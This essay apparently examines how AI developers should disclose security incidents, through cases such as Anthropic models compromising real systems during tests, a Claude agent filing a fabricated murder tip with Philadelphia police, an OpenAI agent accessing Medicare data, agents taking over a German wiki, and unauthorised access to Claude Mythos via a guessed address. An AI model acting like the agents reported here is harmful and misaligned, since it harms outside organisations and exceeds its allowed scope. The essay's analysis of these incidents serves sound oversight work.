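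> Our storage and network records confirm that on 4 March somebody used a contractor's account to copy 60 test reports on an unreleased model. We have found no sign that anyone copied the model itself or any customer data, but our records go back only to 20 February. We think an outsider probably stole the contractor's password, but we have low confidence in this because we have not yet examined the contractor's laptop. We do not know who took the reports or where they are now. Some of the reports describe flaws in other companies' software, and we have contacted those companies. We have also closed the contractor's account and replaced every password that could open the reports. Our customers do not need to do anything. We will publish an update by 18 March, even if we have learned nothing new.

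The developer says when its records begin so that readers can judge how much weight to give a finding of "no sign". It states its estimate of the probability separately from its confidence in that estimate, as US intelligence analysts must. It also promises an update on a fixed date so that victims don't have to guess whether a long silence means the case is closed.

If only one contractor had access, the word "contractor" would identify that person to colleagues, so the developer should write "an account" instead. It should also avoid calling the intruder "sophisticated" without evidence. Readers may take the word to mean a foreign state, and it implies, conveniently for the developer, that no company could have kept the intruder out.

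### Correcting the first statement

Anthropic had to add to its account of how its models broke into other organisations' systems. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three such incidents, all during tests of the models' hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said it had told Claude that the tests were simulations with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, the test environments were connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

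Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. That set included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

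Publishing the first three incidents before the search was complete was reasonable, because other organisations could learn from them straight away. But readers can easily take a number in a first statement as final. A developer in this position should write "three so far", explain which records it searched and how, and say whether it is still looking, so that a fourth case would not contradict the first statement.

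When a developer has to correct a mistake, it should publish a new statement and add a dated note to the original, because people will keep finding and quoting the original. The note should give the old claim, the new one and the evidence for the change. If the developer wrongly suggested that a particular person or company was responsible, it should also contact them directly and publish the correction as prominently as the accusation.

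### OpenAI's silence about the 2023 forum intrusion

OpenAI told its employees about an intrusion in 2023 but did not tell the public. The intruder had got into an online forum where staff discussed their work and taken details of how the company designed its AI technologies, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives described the intrusion at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). The public did not learn of it until July 2024, when anonymous sources spoke to The New York Times.

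According to the sources, OpenAI executives did not tell the public about the intrusion because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell law enforcement because they did not believe the intruder had links to a foreign government. The Daily Beast also reported that OpenAI never informed the FBI.

The reason for not telling the public is easier to defend. No customer had to change a password, and breach-notification laws generally do not cover a company's own secrets. The executives did tell the entire workforce about the intrusion, but that made it unlikely to stay secret. When it became public, OpenAI had to respond to other people's account of it.

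OpenAI's reason for not telling the FBI is much weaker. It believed that no government was involved, but a company can rarely rule out a foreign sponsor from its own logs. The FBI was best able to check, because it could have compared the intruder's methods and network addresses with those in other cases. None of the published accounts explains what evidence supported OpenAI's belief.

Even if the executives had been 95% sure that the intruder was a private individual acting alone, there would still have been a 5% chance that someone else, possibly a state, was behind the theft. That is twice the chance at which the precaution in the earlier example became worth taking. Talking to the FBI takes staff time and means losing some control over the investigation, but these drawbacks would probably have been small compared with the value of the company's research.

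Employees raised a different objection, which holds even if the executives were right about the intruder. GZERO Media reported that they worried that if a private individual could get in, so could a foreign adversary such as China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed over an alleged leak, took concerns about foreign adversaries to the board. Knowing who the intruder was helps the company judge what is likely to happen to the stolen information, but is little help in working out who else could use the same weakness. A private individual could also later sell the information to a government.

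### What Anthropic could say about access to Mythos

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had been using Anthropic's newly announced model, Claude Mythos Preview, since the day of its announcement. The group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic was not yet ready to confirm the intrusion. It considered the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks and had released it only for limited testing.

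The Next Web described the group as members of a private Discord channel who gathered information about unreleased models. They had apparently guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. According to Fortune (2026), one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the guess drew on information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. If so, an ordinary-looking detail leaked from one company helped people get into another company's most restricted model.

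Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment. It added that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had seen no indication that the activity had spread further. Anthropic did not confirm that the access had happened. That caution was understandable for a day or two, but a live demonstration is strong evidence that somebody had access.

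Anthropic could not yet say whether anyone else had used the same route. This group had talked to reporters, but a spy or a criminal would have kept quiet. Outsiders also could not be sure what the group had done with the model. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the group had not used it for cyberattacks. The only good way to check would have been to read the group's requests, if Anthropic or the supplier had kept them.

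Bloomberg reported, according to Fortune, that the group still had access. If that was true, ending that access was more urgent than identifying the group's members, and the public needed to know when Anthropic had ended it. The reports did not suggest that the group had copied the model's weights, so closing the route would have stopped the group from using the model. A company cannot stop people from using a stolen copy. In a case like this, a developer should explain the difference between unauthorised access and stolen weights in its first statement, because many readers will assume that "unauthorised access" to a model means somebody has stolen it.

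### How long victims waited in 2026

According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, developers often took weeks or months to disclose that their AI agents had broken into or misused other organisations' systems in 2026. Like a developer whose files have disappeared, the victims did not know who was responsible, and sometimes did not know that anything had happened.

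The best-documented delay occurred in Philadelphia. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip to a police website about unsolved murders, posing as someone who might have information. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

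Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 October and published a report on 9 October. The police therefore learned of the problem 81 days after the tip was sent, which is closer to three months than to the "two-month delay" they called unacceptable. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays the BBC's coverage, gives the same dates.

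Almost 90% of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have helped the police more than faster notification once the tip was found. But the last nine days are harder to excuse. Uncertainty about the source cannot explain them, because Anthropic knew that its own model had sent the tip and who had received it. Anthropic may have wanted to look for similar incidents first, since its report covered several kinds of incident, but it could have written to the police while it looked.

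Anthropic said the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact. For the fake murder tip its model sent to Philadelphia police, that was largely because the police's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the police as saying that this did not make the incident less serious. Until Anthropic contacted the police, it could hardly have known whether detectives had spent weeks following a false lead. A developer should therefore not delay a notice because the harm looks small from its side.

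In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website and accessed private data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's opinion article says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, apparently about this breach. That is three days longer than the police waited in Philadelphia, but the total alone does not show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it.

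Anthropic's fourth hacking incident took longer to discover. It happened in January, and staff found the relevant transcripts in August, so Anthropic could not have told the affected organisation for at least six months.

A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, but OpenAI confirmed the attack only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) wrote that unnamed OpenAI employees had known about it for weeks. If so, OpenAI had the information and did not publish it, and better monitoring would not have prevented the delay.

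Jay Clayton, who leads the federal task force on AI, expects developers to do more than notify affected parties. According to MeriTalk, he said he had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected patch their systems. A small organisation may not have anyone who can interpret a list of network addresses, so an offer of help may be worth more to it than a long technical report.

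### Sharing between developers

The main channel between the largest AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published on 12 May 2026, explains how the agreement works.

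Members can share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a way to make a model ignore its safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details of possible attackers, their methods and technical indicators
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety and security purposes, including detecting threats, preparing for incidents and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. These limits matter because the members are competitors. A developer that describes how a thief reached its weights does not want a rival to learn how it trains its models, and competition law restricts what rivals can discuss. The Forum says it designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

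An attempted theft of weights fits the category of threats well, and a member could share the intruder's addresses without knowing who the intruder was. A leaked memo fits less well because the category concerns access to models. Members should be especially careful with suspicions about individuals. If a developer told five competitors that it suspected a particular engineer, she might never work for a leading AI company again, even if the suspicion was wrong. A description of how the files were taken might help the competitors defend their systems, but her name rarely would.

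The agreement's narrow membership seriously limits it. Companies such as xAI and Mistral are not members, and neither are suppliers like Mercor, whose leak reportedly helped the group that gained access to Mythos. The Forum reports that sharing led to concrete improvements in the first year but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot tell how useful it has been. The Forum plans to bring in more developers and is exploring what to share with governments.

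The Forum's brief separates the continuing exchange of information between companies from formal incident reports to an authority and from containing an incident. It warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. That is probably true, but if a theft is serious enough to report, lawmakers should not let a developer escape that duty by telling its competitors first.

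In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over sharing technical indicators, and exempts that sharing from antitrust law. A company must first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. According to CNA, the Act was due to expire in December 2026. A 2025 SC Media opinion article, *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan*, warned that companies and the government would respond to threats more slowly without it. If Congress lets the Act lapse, companies can still share indicators, but their lawyers are likely to take longer to approve each exchange.

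A developer whose list of software flaws has been stolen can also report the flaws to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle collects flaws discovered by AI models, checks them, and coordinates repairs with software makers. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq advises companies to consider liability and confidentiality before they take part. The developer can report the flaws before it knows who stole the list, because software makers need to fix them regardless of who has it.

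### Publishing early or waiting

Early publication can reach victims the developer does not know about. A company that reads about an intruder's methods may find the same traces in its own logs and come forward with evidence. Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* dates OpenAI's admission that they were its own to the following week. The announcement did not identify the source by itself, but it did not prevent the identification. The forum intrusion, the German wiki and Mythos cases suggest that somebody else will often publish the story if the developer doesn't.

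Developers have four main reasons to wait, and they justify different kinds of delay.

A public statement can alert an intruder who is still inside the network. The intruder may then delete evidence, copy more files or switch to an account that investigators have not found. This is a good reason to wait a few days while staff prepare to cut off all the intruder's access at once. The reason is much weaker once access has been cut off, because an intruder whose passwords have all stopped working already knows they have been detected. It also does not justify failing to warn a victim, since the developer can usually do that in private.

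The danger of a wrong accusation is a reason to leave out the suspect's name but not to withhold the whole statement, since a developer can describe a theft in full without mentioning any suspects.

The developer's interests may conflict with its victims' when it faces legal liability. A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called the lawsuit completely without merit. A lawyer who expects a case like this will want the company to publish as little as possible. But silence also creates legal risks. If a customer loses money because nobody told it to replace a stolen key, a court may ask why the developer waited. A short statement of facts that investigators have checked is usually safer than a long explanation or silence.

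A detailed public account can help imitators. If Anthropic's first statement had explained how the group found Mythos, others might have tried the same method before the company closed the route. A developer can tell the public that somebody got in through a supplier, give the technical details privately to organisations that need them, and publish the rest after fixing the weakness. If it cannot fix the weakness quickly, it should consider taking the service offline rather than hoping nobody else finds it.

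The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies that would have to meet the reporting deadlines, warns against short deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. It says such deadlines will either produce unreliable reports or place an unrealistic burden on the company. This is a good reason not to demand a complete explanation in three days, but a weak argument against requiring a first notice that is openly incomplete.

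### Safe harbours and confidential reports

GovAI's proposed safe harbours would reduce the legal risk of reporting. Confidential reporting would reduce the risk to a company's reputation, because officials could learn about an incident without making it public.

On 12 November 2026, the federal task force on AI discussed reporting standards and legal relief, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg, as relayed in Arabic by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, cited an unnamed official who said task force officials had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. This account is better evidence for such a plan than the software vendor's page that made a similar claim.

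In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. CNA's account describes relief for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks and weaknesses. A developer that was the victim of a theft might qualify under any of these versions. A developer whose agent had attacked another company would qualify only if the relief also covered attackers, which would be hard to reconcile with Clayton's statement in October that developers are responsible for what their products do.

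The relief is also only a recommendation to agencies. Customers and shareholders could still sue, and state attorneys general would not have to follow it. On 3 December, the task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord, and they agreed on dates for audits and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists no milestones for incident reports.

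A safe harbour would be most useful for a company that does not yet know what happened. An honest early report may contain mistakes, particularly about the source, and a company that fears punishment for them will wait until it is certain. The safe harbour should therefore protect an estimate that later proves wrong, as long as the company described its evidence honestly and corrected the estimate when it learned more. It should not protect a company that left its victims uninformed, so lawmakers could make prompt notice to every known victim a condition of protection.

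Confidential reports also don't help victims unless somebody passes the information on. They do let officials link incidents, as CISA already does, and a company may be more candid if its competitors and customers won't read its report. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), a White House framework for overseeing the most powerful models included no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that unreleased models cause. Officials who receive confidential reports should at least publish regular summaries of the kinds of incident, how long detection took and how many remain unexplained.

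Aviation offers a model that has worked for decades. American pilots can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Unlike pilots, who usually know what they did, an AI developer may be reporting an incident it cannot explain.

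Without waiting for lawmakers, a developer could apply part of this idea to its own staff by promising not to dismiss anyone who admits within a few days to having caused a leak by accident. The promise would not persuade a spy to confess, but an engineer who left a folder open to the public might come forward, which could spare investigators months of looking for a theft that never happened.
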